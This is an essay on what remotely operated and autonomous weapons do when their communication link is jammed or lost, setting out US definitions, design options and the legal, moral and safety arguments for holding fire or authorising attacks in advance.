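# Human command over weapons when communications fail: self-defence, fire support and military doctrine

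## What a human-in-the-loop weapon does when its link fails

A human-in-the-loop weapon attacks a target only after a person has selected that target and ordered the attack. Most of the armed drones and ground robots now used in Ukraine work this way. The operator may be in a cellar a few hundred metres away or, for larger aircraft, on another continent, and sends the order by radio, cable or satellite. Link loss is the interruption or serious degradation of that connection. A tank crew can keep fighting if its radio fails, but a remotely operated gun that loses its link may be impossible to fire even when it is loaded, aimed and working.

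A failed link can affect two military tasks, fire support and unit self-defence. Fire support is artillery, missile, air or direct fire (from a weapon whose gunner can see the target) that helps troops in contact with an enemy. Unit self-defence is a commander's right and duty to protect the unit from an attack under way or about to begin. Armed forces and their critics disagree about how much loss of either is acceptable to keep a person in command. How much is lost depends largely on what the weapon does in the minutes after the link fails, and designs differ on this more than one would expect from the phrase "human in the loop".

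Some units already rely heavily on such weapons. In the summer of 2025 a single Ukrainian ground robot with a machine gun, the Droid TW 12.7, defended a road intersection for 45 days while its operator sat some 10 kilometres away, according to a Ukrainian corps spokesperson quoted in Washington Technology's *A Ukrainian ground robot defended a position from Russian assault* (2026). The spokesperson is not an independent source, but the arrangement is typical. RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026) notes that ground robots are mostly still remotely operated and need a constant control link. Enemy jamming can interrupt that link.

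### Where the order sits in an engagement

An engagement is the series of steps that leads to an attack on a chosen target. Soldiers call it the detect-to-engage sequence, or kill chain, and Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, follows this usage in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021). For a gun robot, the sequence might start when a camera picks up movement (detect). The operator or software works out that the source is an armoured carrier and not a farm truck (identify). Someone decides to attack this carrier (select). Someone with authority under the rules of engagement, the orders that state when and against whom forces may use force, gives permission (authorise). The gun fires. The operator then looks at what happened and decides whether to shoot again (assess).

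Several people may share these steps. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, counts three to six people behind one first-person-view drone in Ukraine, including a pilot, someone watching the sensor feeds and a commander who decides whether to engage. Software can take over some of the other work. DevDroid, the Droid's maker, has added a system that helps operators detect and identify enemy soldiers at longer range, according to the Lowy Institute's *Ukraine ground robots are increasingly going offensive*. A person still selects targets and authorises attacks, so the weapon is still human-in-the-loop.

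An operator-supervised autonomous weapon detects, identifies and selects targets and fires by itself, while an operator watches and can stop it. The Patriot air defence system and the Aegis system on US warships both have modes of this kind, for raids too large for human operators to handle target by target. With a fully autonomous weapon that has no supervisor, the last human act is switching it on. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress, gives the common shorthand for the three arrangements: human in the loop, on the loop and out of the loop. It matches them to the categories in *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the U.S. Department of Defense directive that sets US policy. In June 2026 the White House ordered the Pentagon to revise the directive. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once switched on, can select and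 engage targets with no further action by an operator. Operator-supervised weapons are a subclass of these. A semi-autonomous weapon system is intended to engage only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected.

None of these definitions requires the person to stay in contact with the weapon until impact. Work distinguishes the two types by the order of events. A human chooses a semi-autonomous weapon's target before activating it, whereas an autonomous weapon selects its own target after a human activates it. The first mass-produced American weapon with autonomous functions, the Mk-24 "Fido" torpedo of 1943, was used on human command but had no communications link. An aircraft dropped it against a German submarine, and the torpedo used its hydrophones to home in on the target.

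A weapon can need a human command without needing a live link. Firlej and Taeihagh (2020), in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, separate four functions of a weapon (trigger, targeting, navigation and mobility), each of which may or may not depend on a person. The Samsung SGR-1 sentry gun, as they describe it, finds targets with motion detectors but cannot pull its own trigger, so without its operator it can detect targets but not fire. Their other example, a precision-guided munition, leaves the targeting to a person but moves and detonates by itself, so it still hits the target that person chose if the link fails after launch.

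### How links fail

Jamming is the cause of link failure that soldiers in Ukraine most visibly worry about. A transmitter floods the weapon's radio frequencies until its receiver can no longer pick out the operator's signal. Hills, buildings and wet woodland can also block or weaken radio waves. Distance weakens them too, and the curve of the Earth limits the range of direct links along the ground. Two antennas two metres above level ground lose line of sight at about ten kilometres, so a robot at the Droid's range generally needs a relay on a mast, a drone or a satellite. The link also breaks if a shell fragment cuts the robot's antenna or a shell kills the operator.

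Unlike other causes of link failure, radio silence is imposed by a force on itself. A transmitter gives away its position to anyone with direction-finding equipment, so a unit that wants to stay hidden may switch its radios off. US Army researchers have worked on ways for robots to settle conflicting goals with very few messages, partly with covert missions in mind, according to SpaceWar's *Army technique enhances robot battlefield operations*. The commander knows when radio silence will begin and can give orders first, which isn't possible when jamming starts without warning.

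The weapon's software usually detects only that messages have stopped arriving. It cannot easily tell whether a hill is blocking the signal, a jammer is interfering with it or the operator is dead, so designers generally have to choose one response that is acceptable in all these cases.

### Five things the weapon can do

Many systems have no planned response to a lost link. CSIS writes that most uncrewed systems then become "scrap that falls out of the sky or drifts off course". Ground robots do little better. According to Euromaidan Press' *Problem with Ukraine's 25,000 combat robots isn't hardware*, a brief loss of connection does not mean that the robot "pauses gracefully". Designers and commanders who plan for link loss have five basic options. The right-hand column applies the US definitions.

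| After link loss the weapon... | Who selects the target | US category |
|---|---|---|
| holds fire in place | nobody; there is no new attack | semi-autonomous |
| withdraws, or loiters until the link returns | nobody; there is no new attack | semi-autonomous |
| continues against a target already selected | a person, before the link failed | semi-autonomous |
| fires only at incoming threats | the weapon | autonomous (operator-supervised if a person can still stop it) |
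| searches for and attacks new targets within set limits | the weapon | autonomous |

A hold-fire default, the simplest to state, is a design or rule under which a weapon that loses its link attacks nothing new. Engineers have built it into hardware for years. *Robot deployed weapon system and safing method*, a US patent (Deguire, Morin and Platt, 2011), describes an armed robot whose control link makes the weapon safe if the operator hits a stop switch or the link degrades. A weapon that drives back to its base or circles overhead follows the same rule while it keeps moving. It may need very capable navigation software, but the US categories depend on who selects and engages targets, not on how the weapon steers.

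When the link fails, most semi-autonomous weapons in use today are useful because they can continue against a target already selected. Earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, an American loitering munition (a small drone that circles until it dives on a target), could pursue a target the operator had selected even after the data link failed, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026). In Operation Spiderweb, the Ukrainian drone raid on Russian airfields in June 2025, operators picked the final target groups on their screens, and the drones could correct their flight path and complete the attack after losing the signal.

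A weapon that fires at incoming threats after losing its link is autonomous, because no person has selected the rocket or drone it shoots down. Whether it is also operator-supervised is less clear. The U.S. Department of Defense definition requires that operators be able to step in and end an engagement "including in the event of a weapon system failure", and the same glossary lists jamming and communications degradation among the causes of failure. A weapon on a crewed ship easily meets this requirement because the crew can reach the switch, but a distant robot may not if its only stop command travels over the jammed link.

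A weapon that loses its link has the most freedom if it may search for new targets, though in practice that freedom is limited. The literature describes weapons that search only an assigned area for a set time and attack only objects that match a stored library of targets. Russia's V2U drone may be a weapon of this kind. Ukrainian intelligence calls it autonomous, and Just Security reports that it can select and engage targets where jamming prevents radio control. CSIS also calls it fully autonomous, but says in the same passage that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy on a single platform.

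A missing link does not show whether a weapon is autonomous. A 2021 UN report described Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones attacking convoys and retreating fighters in Libya without a data connection to an operator. Some analysts concluded that the drones were fully autonomous, which the manufacturer disputed. The answer depends on whether a person had selected those convoys and fighters beforehand, and the missing connection cannot show that. The directive treats a weapon with both semi-autonomous and autonomous modes as autonomous, so a remotely operated gun that starts selecting and attacking targets on its own when the signal drops counts as autonomous from the day its developers give it that mode, even while an operator controls it.

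### "This formation of tanks" and "any tank of this model"

US policy allows a semi-autonomous weapon to choose among several targets if an operator has selected the group. The US Department of Defense defines a specific target group as a discrete group of potential targets, such as "a particular formation of enemy tanks", but not a particular model of tank.

An officer who selects the eight tanks by the river crossing has looked at them, or at a picture of them, and decided that these vehicles, in this place and at this hour, are enemy and worth attacking. The weapon is permitted to hit only those eight. If the officer instead authorises attacks on "any tank of this model", the targets depend on what drives into view later. One such tank may have a crew trying to surrender. Another may belong to the officer's own side, a real risk in Ukraine, where both armies field the T-72. Nobody has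 judged those vehicles, so the weapon is selecting the targets.

Semi-autonomous weapons are harder to distinguish from autonomous ones on the battlefield, because sensors mostly recognise types of target rather than particular targets. The CBU-105, a bomb that US forces used in Iraq in 2003, releases 40 small munitions, each of which finds and attacks an armoured vehicle by itself. Their sensors cannot tell one tank formation from another. Work explains that the Pentagon still counts such weapons as semi-autonomous because a human has selected the group of vehicles below. This is reasonable because the munitions cover an area of roughly 460 by 150 metres and strike within seconds, so there is little chance for anything else to enter the area. LOCAAS, an experimental American munition for hunting missile launchers, also compared what its sensors detected with a list of target types, but it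 searched about 160 square kilometres, more than two thousand times the area. Work classes it as autonomous. The Pentagon never fielded it, because its leaders thought the risk of unintended engagements (force used against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to attack) was too high. A data link to an operator could have solved the problem, but it would have added cost and a new vulnerability.

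Just Security offers a case that falls between the two. A brigade sends a drone swarm against a tank formation that scouts spotted 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered to find cover by the time the swarm arrives. The article leaves open whether the drones may hunt for them one by one, but suggests that the chain of human judgment has probably broken. The distances support this view, since a tank moving at 30 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within 10 kilometres after 20 minutes. That is an area of about 300 square kilometres, nearly twice the LOCAAS search area. Similarly, an older American anti-ship missile, the TASM, flew towards a ship that the launching crew had chosen and, if it found nothing there, searched the area that the ship could have reached since launch. Work classes it as an autonomous weapon. The same problem can arise when a weapon continues against a selected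 target after losing its link, because the longer it searches and the further the target may have moved, the less the original human choice determines what it hits.

### A platoon loses its gun vehicle's link

In an invented case, thirty soldiers are attacking a trench across 400 metres of open field. The platoon's uncrewed gun vehicle, a tracked robot with a heavy machine gun, stands on a rise to their left, and its operator sits two kilometres back. The operator has selected an enemy machine-gun post at the near end of the trench and ordered the vehicle to keep firing at it, so that the enemy crew stay down while the platoon crosses. When the soldiers are halfway across, a jammer cuts the link. Within a minute, a second enemy machine gun opens fire from a barn, and a small explosive drone turns towards the vehicle.

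If the vehicle stays where it is and holds its fire, the platoon loses covering fire when it needs it most. The post in the trench can shoot again, the vehicle no longer threatens the barn, and the drone has a stationary target. But the vehicle shoots nobody by mistake, and the platoon leader can predict what it will do, provided someone has told him the link is down.

If the vehicle withdraws, the soldiers lose the same covering fire. It reverses down the far side of the rise, where it may escape the drone and may regain the signal. If the signal returns, the operator can bring the vehicle back, but this takes minutes that soldiers lying in an open field may not have.

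A vehicle that continues against its selected target keeps the trench post under fire but does nothing about the barn. This becomes more dangerous as the order ages, because the first soldiers will reach the trench in a few minutes and a vehicle that cannot receive a ceasefire will be shooting into it. The order therefore has to set limits in advance, such as a end time, a number of rounds or how far the barrel may swing. The U.S. Department of Defense directive requires a weapon that cannot complete an engagement within the intended time and area to stop or obtain new input from an operator, so a vehicle whose link is down must stop.

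If the vehicle fires only at incoming threats, it engages the drone and may survive. That protects the vehicle but not necessarily the platoon. What else it fires at depends on how its designers defined a threat. If only objects flying at the vehicle count, the soldiers get no help against either machine gun. If anyone shooting at the vehicle counts, the barn crew become targets as soon as they shift their aim to it, and the software is choosing people to attack based on muzzle flashes.

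Only a vehicle that searches for new targets can attack the barn without being told to. It might be limited to the ground between the trench and the barn, to a period of ten minutes, and to machine-gun crews. Within those limits, it would still have to tell attackers from defenders once they are mixed together in the trench, and a defender raising a rifle from one throwing it down.

Commanders can combine these behaviours, for instance by letting the vehicle continue the ordered attack for three minutes and then withdraw. The timing of the human order matters as much as the choice of behaviour. If the jamming starts two minutes earlier, before the operator has picked out the trench post, a vehicle set to continue against selected targets has no target and will not fire, just like one set to hold fire. But if the operator has found both machine guns before the platoon leaves cover, and has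 ordered fire on each with a time to stop, the same vehicle can cover the crossing without a link.

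## The case for holding fire without a human command

If the jammed gun vehicle holds its fire, the platoon lies in an open field, exposed to a second machine gun. Those who think it should still hold fire cite law, responsibility, morality and safety. They include the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva-based humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of armed conflict, and Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups. Scharre (2016) makes the safety case for a military audience in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, written at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. He has more reservations than the campaigners.

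Few of them write about jamming specifically. They write about autonomous weapons in general, and a weapon that keeps choosing targets after losing contact with its operator has become autonomous. The four arguments are independent, so someone unconvinced by the moral argument may still accept the safety argument.

### Judging the target at the time of attack

International humanitarian law places three duties on anyone who attacks. Distinction means attacking only fighters and military objectives. Proportionality forbids attacks expected to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage. Precautions include doing everything feasible to verify the target and cancelling the attack if it turns out to be unlawful. All three duties depend on facts that can change. For example, a civilian truck that carries soldiers to the front is a lawful target only while it does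 so, and a soldier who surrenders or is too badly wounded to fight may no longer be attacked.

The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) gives the fullest version of the legal argument. It says that the people who plan, decide on and carry out an attack must judge whether it is lawful, and cannot hand that judgement to a machine. An operator with a working link can look at the barn before deciding whether to strike it. Someone who activates an autonomous weapon has to judge beforehand every strike it might make, anywhere in its area of operation and for as long as it is active. The ICRC thinks this is possible only under strict limits, and finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which it could be done for attacks on people. One difficulty is that soldiers have no single agreed way to surrender. The United States and Canada treat a white flag as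 an offer to talk, while France and Belgium treat it as surrender. A sensor may also struggle to distinguish a man laying down his rifle from one about to shoulder it.

The duty to call off an attack bears most directly on link loss. According to the ICRC, instructions issued in advance "will not, on their own, constitute sufficient precautions", because this duty continues while the attack is under way. Scharre retells a case from the Kosovo war in which, on 17 April 1999, an American F-15E crew launched a remotely steered weapon at the reported position of a Serbian radar. Twelve seconds before impact, the picture from the weapon's nose camera cleared, and the crew saw what looked like a church steeple. With three seconds left, the weapons officer steered the weapon into an empty field. If the link had failed, the last human judgement would have been the decision to launch, which was based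 on wrong information.

A hold-fire default has a precedent from 1907, when states agreed that certain sea mines, which are very crude autonomous weapons, must become harmless once the force that laid them loses control of them.

Lawyers disagree about how far the argument extends. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020) describes two camps at a 2019 expert workshop in Stockholm. One held that better technology could eventually meet these duties with less human control during an attack, while the other held that the law requires human judgement however good the technology becomes. Even the ICRC does not rule out every use of force by a weapon without an operator. It sees much less risk in autonomous attacks on objects that are military by nature, such as missiles, tanks and warships, because their status rarely changes between activation and strike.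 The legal argument is therefore strong against a jammed vehicle that targets the machine-gun crew in the barn, and much weaker against one that shoots down the explosive drone.

### Who answers for a wrongful attack

Suppose the jammed vehicle fires on a family sheltering in the barn. To convict someone of a war crime, a court generally has to find that the person acted with intent or knowledge. The operator did not order the attack, and the commander can plausibly say that nobody could have foreseen it. The programmers, the manufacturer and the officials who tested the vehicle each played a limited part, long before the attack and far from it. A soldier who knowingly shot the family could go to prison, but here the court may have nobody to convict.

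States in the United Nations expert group on autonomous weapons agreed in 2019 that accountability cannot pass to machines. Stop Killer Robots' *Box V* (2026), a statement to the same group in March, welcomed the inclusion of this principle in the current draft text. The principle does not settle which person is accountable. A hold-fire default makes that person easier to identify, because someone then has to order every attack.

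Critics answer that a commander who sends out a weapon without good grounds to expect lawful results is responsible for that choice, and that the state can compensate the victims. Defenders of the argument reply that compensation punishes nobody, and that a commander's plea of ignorance becomes more believable as the battlefield becomes more confused. The critics have a fair point about link loss, because people decide what a weapon does when jammed, and an officer who chose to let it search for new targets in a village can be asked to justify that choice. The remaining gap in accountability is for errors that nobody could reasonably have predicted.

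### Machines choosing people

Boulanin and colleagues separate two kinds of moral concern. One is about results, mainly whether civilians suffer more or less harm. The other is about how the decision to kill is made. On this second view, every person, including an enemy soldier, is owed a decision by another human being who can give reasons for it and answer for them. Christof Heyns, then the UN's investigator of unlawful killings, told states in 2016 that autonomous weapons would reduce people to "zeros and ones in the digital scopes of weapons".

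This argument has remained central to the campaign. In 2012 Human Rights Watch wrote that for many people the thought of machines making life-and-death decisions "shocks the conscience". Its representative Bonnie Docherty addressed the UN expert group again on 1 September 2026 (Human Rights Watch, 2026). A week earlier, the UN Secretary-General and the ICRC's president had jointly warned that the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line", meaning machines targeting humans autonomously. Al-Monitor (2026) reported the appeal and added that experts knew of no confirmed case of a fully autonomous weapon directly targeting people.

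One practical argument is that soldiers can choose to spare many enemies whom the law allows them to shoot, such as one who is running away. An autonomous weapon fires when its sensor data match a stored profile. Programming it to recognise a white flag adds one exception but does not restore the soldier's discretion.

Some philosophers say the charge of disrespect is misplaced, because an algorithm that kills an enemy soldier is no more disrespectful than a lion that kills its prey. Defenders of the charge answer that they object to the lack of any human intention towards that particular soldier. Better sensors would not settle this disagreement, because it is not about error rates. Boulanin and colleagues note that even a strict version of the argument might allow autonomous fire at uninhabited military targets such as missiles, rockets and drones.

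### A fault with nobody to stop it

Scharre leaves law and ethics aside. He assumes the weapon works properly and lawfully under most conditions, and asks how much harm it could do when it fails. He calls this its damage potential. It depends on how heavily armed the weapon is, where it operates, how fast it attacks, how much ammunition it carries, how far it can travel, and how long a person takes to notice and correct the fault.

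He compares four weapons that home in on enemy radars. All have the same sensor and the same fault, which makes them mistake friendly or civilian objects for targets. The HARM, an American missile, flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar that a person has picked, so it goes wrong only if some other object is in its narrow view. After one bad shot, the crew can stop firing. The Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition, searches a wide area for more than two and a half hours. It is more likely to find a wrong target, but it can hit only one. The other two are hypothetical drones that carry several missiles each. If the drone needs a person's approval for each launch, the fault may waste one missile before the operator stops it. If it doesn't need approval, the drone can keep attacking wrong targets until it has no missiles left.

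The weapon repeats the error because nothing in it detects the mistake. A gunner who sees a friendly aircraft go down will normally stop shooting, but software that has classed one friendly aircraft as hostile will class the next one the same way under the same conditions.

Identical weapons also share their faults, because they run the same software. Soldiers make mistakes too, but thousands of them are unlikely to make the same mistake at once. A fleet of autonomous weapons could therefore have a lower error rate than human crews and still cause a disaster if a shared fault appears. Jamming increases this risk, although Scharre does not spell out how. One jammer can push every vehicle on a stretch of front into its link-loss behaviour, so a fault in that behaviour would appear in all of them at once.

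Testing reduces the danger but can't remove it. Scharre cites an industry average of 15 to 50 errors per thousand lines of code, which rigorous testing has cut to between 0.1 and 0.5 in some cases. But a modern weapon may run on millions of lines. Some failures also occur when parts that work properly interact in unexpected ways. When eight F-22 fighters first crossed the International Date Line, their onboard computers shut down. The sociologist Charles Perrow called such events "normal accidents". They are rare, but over enough time they are inevitable in complex systems where one failure quickly sets off the next. In war, an enemy also looks for such weaknesses and may send false signals or provoke a predictable reaction.

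Scharre's main military evidence is the Patriot air defence system in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. On 24 March, a battery classified a British Tornado as an incoming missile, the system for identifying friendly aircraft failed, and the operator approved the shot, which killed the crew. On 2 April, another battery detected a missile that did not exist. Its operator brought the launcher to "ready", apparently without realising that in automatic mode this amounted to an order to fire, and the missile it launched killed the pilot of an American F/A-18. These were two of the Patriot's 11 engagements in the campaign. Given 60 batteries and 41,000 allied sorties, both events were very unlikely, but Scharre argues that unlikely events happen when there are enough encounters. A weapon with a 1 in 10,000 chance of attacking a friendly aircraft it meets would attack about a hundred in a million encounters.

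People did not prevent either shootdown, but they did interrupt the series, because the army put its Patriots on standby after the first. Scharre compares the operator to a circuit breaker in a financial market, because requiring approval for each shot keeps one failure from leading straight to the next. A distant robot has no crew beside it to switch it off. If its radio fails and it is allowed to keep selecting targets, it loses that safeguard, probably while an enemy is actively interfering with it.

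Scharre names three of the possible ways a weapon could behave after losing its communications link. A "fail-safe" weapon attacks only targets already authorised, a "fail-dangerous" weapon may also use limited lethal force to defend itself, and a "fail-deadly" weapon may attack new targets as well.

The reasoning is sound, but there is little evidence for the worst outcome. Neither Patriot case involved a lost link, and a fleet attacking its own side is still hypothetical. The danger also depends on the weapon. A gun vehicle with a few hundred rounds and a barrel that cannot turn past a set angle could do far less damage than a missile-carrying drone that patrols for a day. However, the soldiers the vehicle supports are among the people most likely to be in its line of fire.

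### Limits and exceptions

Boulanin and colleagues, who worked at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and the ICRC but wrote in their own names, proposed three kinds of limit in 2020. Armed forces can restrict the weapon itself, including its types of target, area of operation and running time. They can control its surroundings, by using it only where there are no civilians or by keeping civilians out. They can also require a person to supervise it and step in. Losing the communications link removes that supervision, so the other two kinds of limit must be enough on their own. Boulanin and colleagues thought supervision necessary in all but the most static and predictable settings. That exception might cover a weapon with a jammed link guarding an empty stretch of sea, but hardly one supporting an assault on a trench.

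The ICRC now wants firmer rules, though its advocacy paper (2026) states that the aim is "not to ban all autonomous weapons". The ICRC would ban those whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and those that target people. It would allow the rest to be used only against objects that are military by nature, in places without civilians, and with limits on time, area and number of strikes. A weapon that its user cannot supervise and switch off would need a mechanism that destroys or neutralises it, with a backup that deactivates it. In August, the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) criticised the draft before states for lacking both the ban on targeting people and the restriction to military objects, and offered wording for each.

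One academic model sets different levels of human control for different weapons. It adapts a five-level scale by the roboticist Noel Sharkey.

| Level | What the person does | When the model allows it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | selects the target and starts the attack | always |
| 2 | chooses among targets that software suggests | always |
| 3 | approves a target that software has selected | by international agreement, for targets planned in advance, or for people and crewed vehicles in places such as the high seas or deserts, if no civilians are there |
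| 4 | watches and can veto | by international agreement, for purely defensive fire at objects |
| 5 | sets the mission and has no further part | never, unless time and area are so tight that the choice of target is still clearly a person's |

The model makes levels 1 and 2 the default, and states would have to agree on every exception. A weapon that loses its link and cannot receive an approval or a veto drops to level 5, so it may not attack anything new, which seems to include an incoming drone. It may still carry out an existing order. Missiles fired at one particular line of enemy tanks, for example, count as level 1 even though nobody guides them after launch. Britain's Brimstone missile had a mode that searched for targets inside a box drawn by the operator, and the model does not count this among its likely exceptions. That mode did not fit the rules of engagement in Afghanistan, so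 in 2007 the Royal Air Force asked for a version that let a person pick the target with a laser.

### A command in name only

The operator who approved the shot at the Tornado was in the loop. An army investigation later criticised a culture of "trusting the system without question", and army researchers described operators who had in effect handed control to the machine. Psychologists call this automation bias. A person who always presses "yes" adds very little to any of the four arguments, because that person has not really judged the target and is unlikely to catch a fault.

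A right of veto means little if the weapon attacks faster than anyone can check. The F-15E crew over Serbia had only seconds, but they had an image, knew what they had to decide and could divert the weapon. American bases have used a similar division of labour in C-RAM, a system that shoots down rockets and mortar rounds. Software tracks friendly aircraft and blocks fire near them. The operator confirms that the target is a rocket or mortar round and that no friendly aircraft is in the way, then authorises the shot.

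A weak link, like a fast weapon, can leave an operator approving attacks without properly judging them. The link may still carry a "yes" to the weapon when it can no longer carry a usable picture to the operator. Scharre thinks that an image of the target and its surroundings needs fairly little bandwidth, and an operator who receives one can still exercise judgement. The words "enemy vehicle" alone are not enough for that. If the weapon held fire only when the link was completely silent, it would therefore carry out some attacks that nobody had properly judged. Holding fire as soon as the picture was lost would avoid this, but the weapon would then hold fire more often.

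### The cost to troops who need the weapon

The main objection is that holding fire harms the wrong people. Soldiers who crossed the field because a gun was covering them may die when it stops firing. An enemy who knows that the gun holds fire by default can also easily disable it by jamming its communications instead of shelling it. Boulanin and colleagues acknowledge that armed forces may see using autonomous weapons as an ethical duty if that reduces the risk to their own troops.

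Scharre has several replies. Jamming is seldom total, and a person in a nearby vehicle may still reach the weapon over a short, jam-resistant link. A fail-safe weapon can still attack targets selected before the link failed, so it is not useless. The vehicle can also defend itself by non-lethal means, and letting the enemy fire first puts no crew at risk. A weapon that picks its own targets when jammed also gives the enemy a different incentive, because someone who can fool its sensors may be able to turn it on its own side. That is worse for the platoon than a weapon that does not fire.

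Scharre doubted that armed forces would need autonomous weapons against people where communications fail, because he expected the important targets there to be radars, missile launchers and airfields. That reply looks weaker since the war in Ukraine, where infantry fight under constant jamming. He also argued that asking a person for approval takes little time against attackers on foot, but this is true only if the request can reach that person.

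The strongest reply is that an unsupervised gun also endangers the soldiers it supports. They are closer to it than anyone else and move through the ground it is firing at, so they would be among the first victims of a fault. Whether they are safer if the gun holds fire or fires unsupervised depends on how often it would hit them and how badly they need its support. Scharre concedes in a footnote that a fail-deadly weapon may sometimes reduce the overall risk to friendly forces. He does not work through such a case, and the only exception he spells out is for the vehicle's own defence.

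## The case for making the human decision before launch

Those who would let a weapon keep attacking after it loses its link still want a person to decide on the attack, but they argue that the decision can come earlier. In an advance authorisation, a person decides before launch, or before the link fails, what a weapon may attack, where and for how long. In the invented trench assault, the operator might have authorised the gun vehicle, before the jamming began, to fire on machine guns between the trench and the barn for the next ten minutes. The platoon would then have kept its covering fire when the second gun started shooting. The dispute is over whether the operator, who had never seen that gun, would really have decided to attack its crew.

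### Human judgement and the tactical loop

In *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Michael Horowitz (2025) argues that a human decision made before launch can be enough, at least for some weapons. Horowitz, a political scientist who worked in the Pentagon office that rewrote the US directive in 2023, wrote the article partly to correct the many American officials who believe that US policy requires a human in the loop. The directive does not contain those words, and Horowitz says the omission was deliberate. It requires an appropriate level of human judgement over the use of force. He takes this to mean that an accountable person must make an informed decision before the weapon uses force, but need not see the target or be able to call off the attack.

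Horowitz thinks much of the confusion comes from mixing up two levels of command. At the operational level, someone always authorises lethal force, approves the mission and sends the forces out. At the tactical level, someone may or may not approve each shot. Talk of a "loop" blurs these levels and suggests constant supervision, which even ordinary guided weapons do not have. The US government opposed the phrase "meaningful human control" for the same reason. Horowitz sees human judgement even in the use of the Phalanx, a ship's gun that can fire automatically at incoming missiles, because a person turns on the automatic mode. His one exception is nuclear weapons, for which the United States promised in 2022 to keep a human in the loop.

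A practical reason for making the human decision before launch is that US forces are preparing for a possible war in the Indo-Pacific in which they could not rely on their communications.

### A missile, an aircraft and a tank

Horowitz's easiest example is a future air-to-air missile with an AI seeker, fired where communications do not work. A commander authorises the use of force and an operator launches the missile, which then switches on its seeker, looks for a target with image-recognition software and steers into it. Nobody can override it after launch. Horowitz says the human decision is the same as in launching an AIM-120, a radar-guided American missile already in service, and that only the seeker is smarter. This understates the change a little, because a pilot normally fires an AIM-120 at an aircraft already on the radar, while the new missile finds its own target. But the new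 missile flies for a few minutes at most and can hit only one thing.

The US Air Force is also developing uncrewed jets called collaborative combat aircraft, which fly with a human pilot who oversees any use of force. Horowitz imagines a second generation that a commander sends into an active war zone with authority to attack enemy bombers. In his scenario, the software has passed the Pentagon's tests and has shown it can pick out the right aircraft. The jets launch missiles at bombers as they identify them, and the commander who sent them is accountable for the result. Horowitz calls this a harder case. One human decision covers a whole mission and several shots, so a fault could be repeated, which is Scharre's worry. The choice of target still reduces the risk of a mistaken attack, because a bomber is a large machine of a known type and airliners mostly keep away from active war zones.

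An autonomous tank is harder still. Horowitz calls it probably one of the hardest things to create and test, because it could meet so many different circumstances and targets. In one afternoon in a town, it might come across enemy armour, a tractor, its own side's infantry, a family in a car and a soldier with his hands up, some half hidden by walls or smoke, and testers cannot try every combination. Horowitz expects such a tank to need a lot of human oversight and a narrow mission unless AI improves substantially. His rule of thumb is that the "cleaner" the battlefield is, the easier it is to use autonomous weapons responsibly. He also thinks it is far easier to show that software can recognise a ship or a plane than that it can judge whether a particular person is a combatant.

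The tank is a harder case than the missile because its commander is less able to foresee what it will do. Accountability alone cannot explain the difference, since a commander sends out both weapons. The gun vehicle at the trench is much more like the tank than the missile. Horowitz therefore makes a good case for letting some weapons fight without a link, but a weak one for that vehicle, because the jammer removes the oversight he thinks a ground weapon needs.

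### Control through limits

In *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, the philosopher Nathan Wood (2026) argues that people can meaningfully control even a weapon that nobody can guide or stop after release. He is answering Human Rights Watch and other campaigners who want human control over each attack. By that standard, he says, it would be objectionable to lay mines against tanks, use missiles that guide themselves after launch or even shell a distant target. He also distinguishes control over a weapon from control over everything it hits. If wind pushes a bullet off course, nobody concludes that the shooter has lost control of the rifle. Someone who fires blindly into the air also controls the gun, but uses it with gross negligence.

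Wood argues that people control an unsupervised weapon through the limits they set beforehand. Some of these limits are physical. A drone that carries one grenade cannot bring down a tall building, and one with a range of five miles cannot attack a city fifty miles away. Others concern place, time and type of target. His main example is an anti-tank weapon that recognises tanks by radar, sound and ground vibration. It can tell a tank from a car but not from a bulldozer or a large farm machine. A commander who knows this can keep it away from building sites, or use it over farmland only at night, when enemy tanks may be out but farmers are probably not. The commander can also require several sensors to detect a tank before the weapon fires, switch off the vibration sensor where soft ground muffles the signal, or load a list of markings that identify objects it must not attack.

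If the weapon hits a bulldozer anyway, Wood still regards it as under human control, because the commander knew of the risk and accepted it. He compares this to a soldier who throws a grenade into a building enemies are firing from, without being certain that no civilians are inside. The comparison does more to establish who is responsible, and so whom a court could question, than to protect people like the bulldozer driver. A grenade also goes off within seconds of the soldier's decision, while an anti-tank weapon might search for targets for much of the night.

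Wood argues that an officer who plans an attack in detail and then releases an autonomous weapon has made the decisions that matter, while an analyst in the loop who approves one target after another because AI software recommends them may have decided very little. The Patriot operator who approved the shot at the British Tornado was arguably closer to the analyst.

He requires that armed forces act in good faith and that whoever releases the weapon understand it. He doubts that anyone should use weapons that keep learning in the field, and he expects more precautions as the time and distance between release and strike increase. He says he is not recommending such weapons, only arguing that a lack of human control is not what rules them out.

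### Putting the order in writing

In *Meaningful Human Command* (2023), Devitt, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, proposes an "advance control directive" for autonomous systems that will operate where people cannot intervene. A commander would sign it before the mission and take responsibility for what the system does under it. Devitt bases the idea on advance care directives, which patients have used since the 1970s to say which treatments they would refuse if they could no longer decide for themselves.

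Before signing, the commander works through possible missions in simulation with lawyers, engineers and operational experts. The simulation slows down fast events and speeds up slow ones so that people can think about them at a human pace. The directive has nine parts. It describes the system and its vulnerabilities, the terrain and weather it can work in, the missions it may carry out and the legal rules that apply. It records the commander's goals and attitude to risk, and divides responsibility for the system's functions between the manufacturer and the commander. The remaining parts cover safety procedures, the recovery of damaged machines and the records the system must keep.

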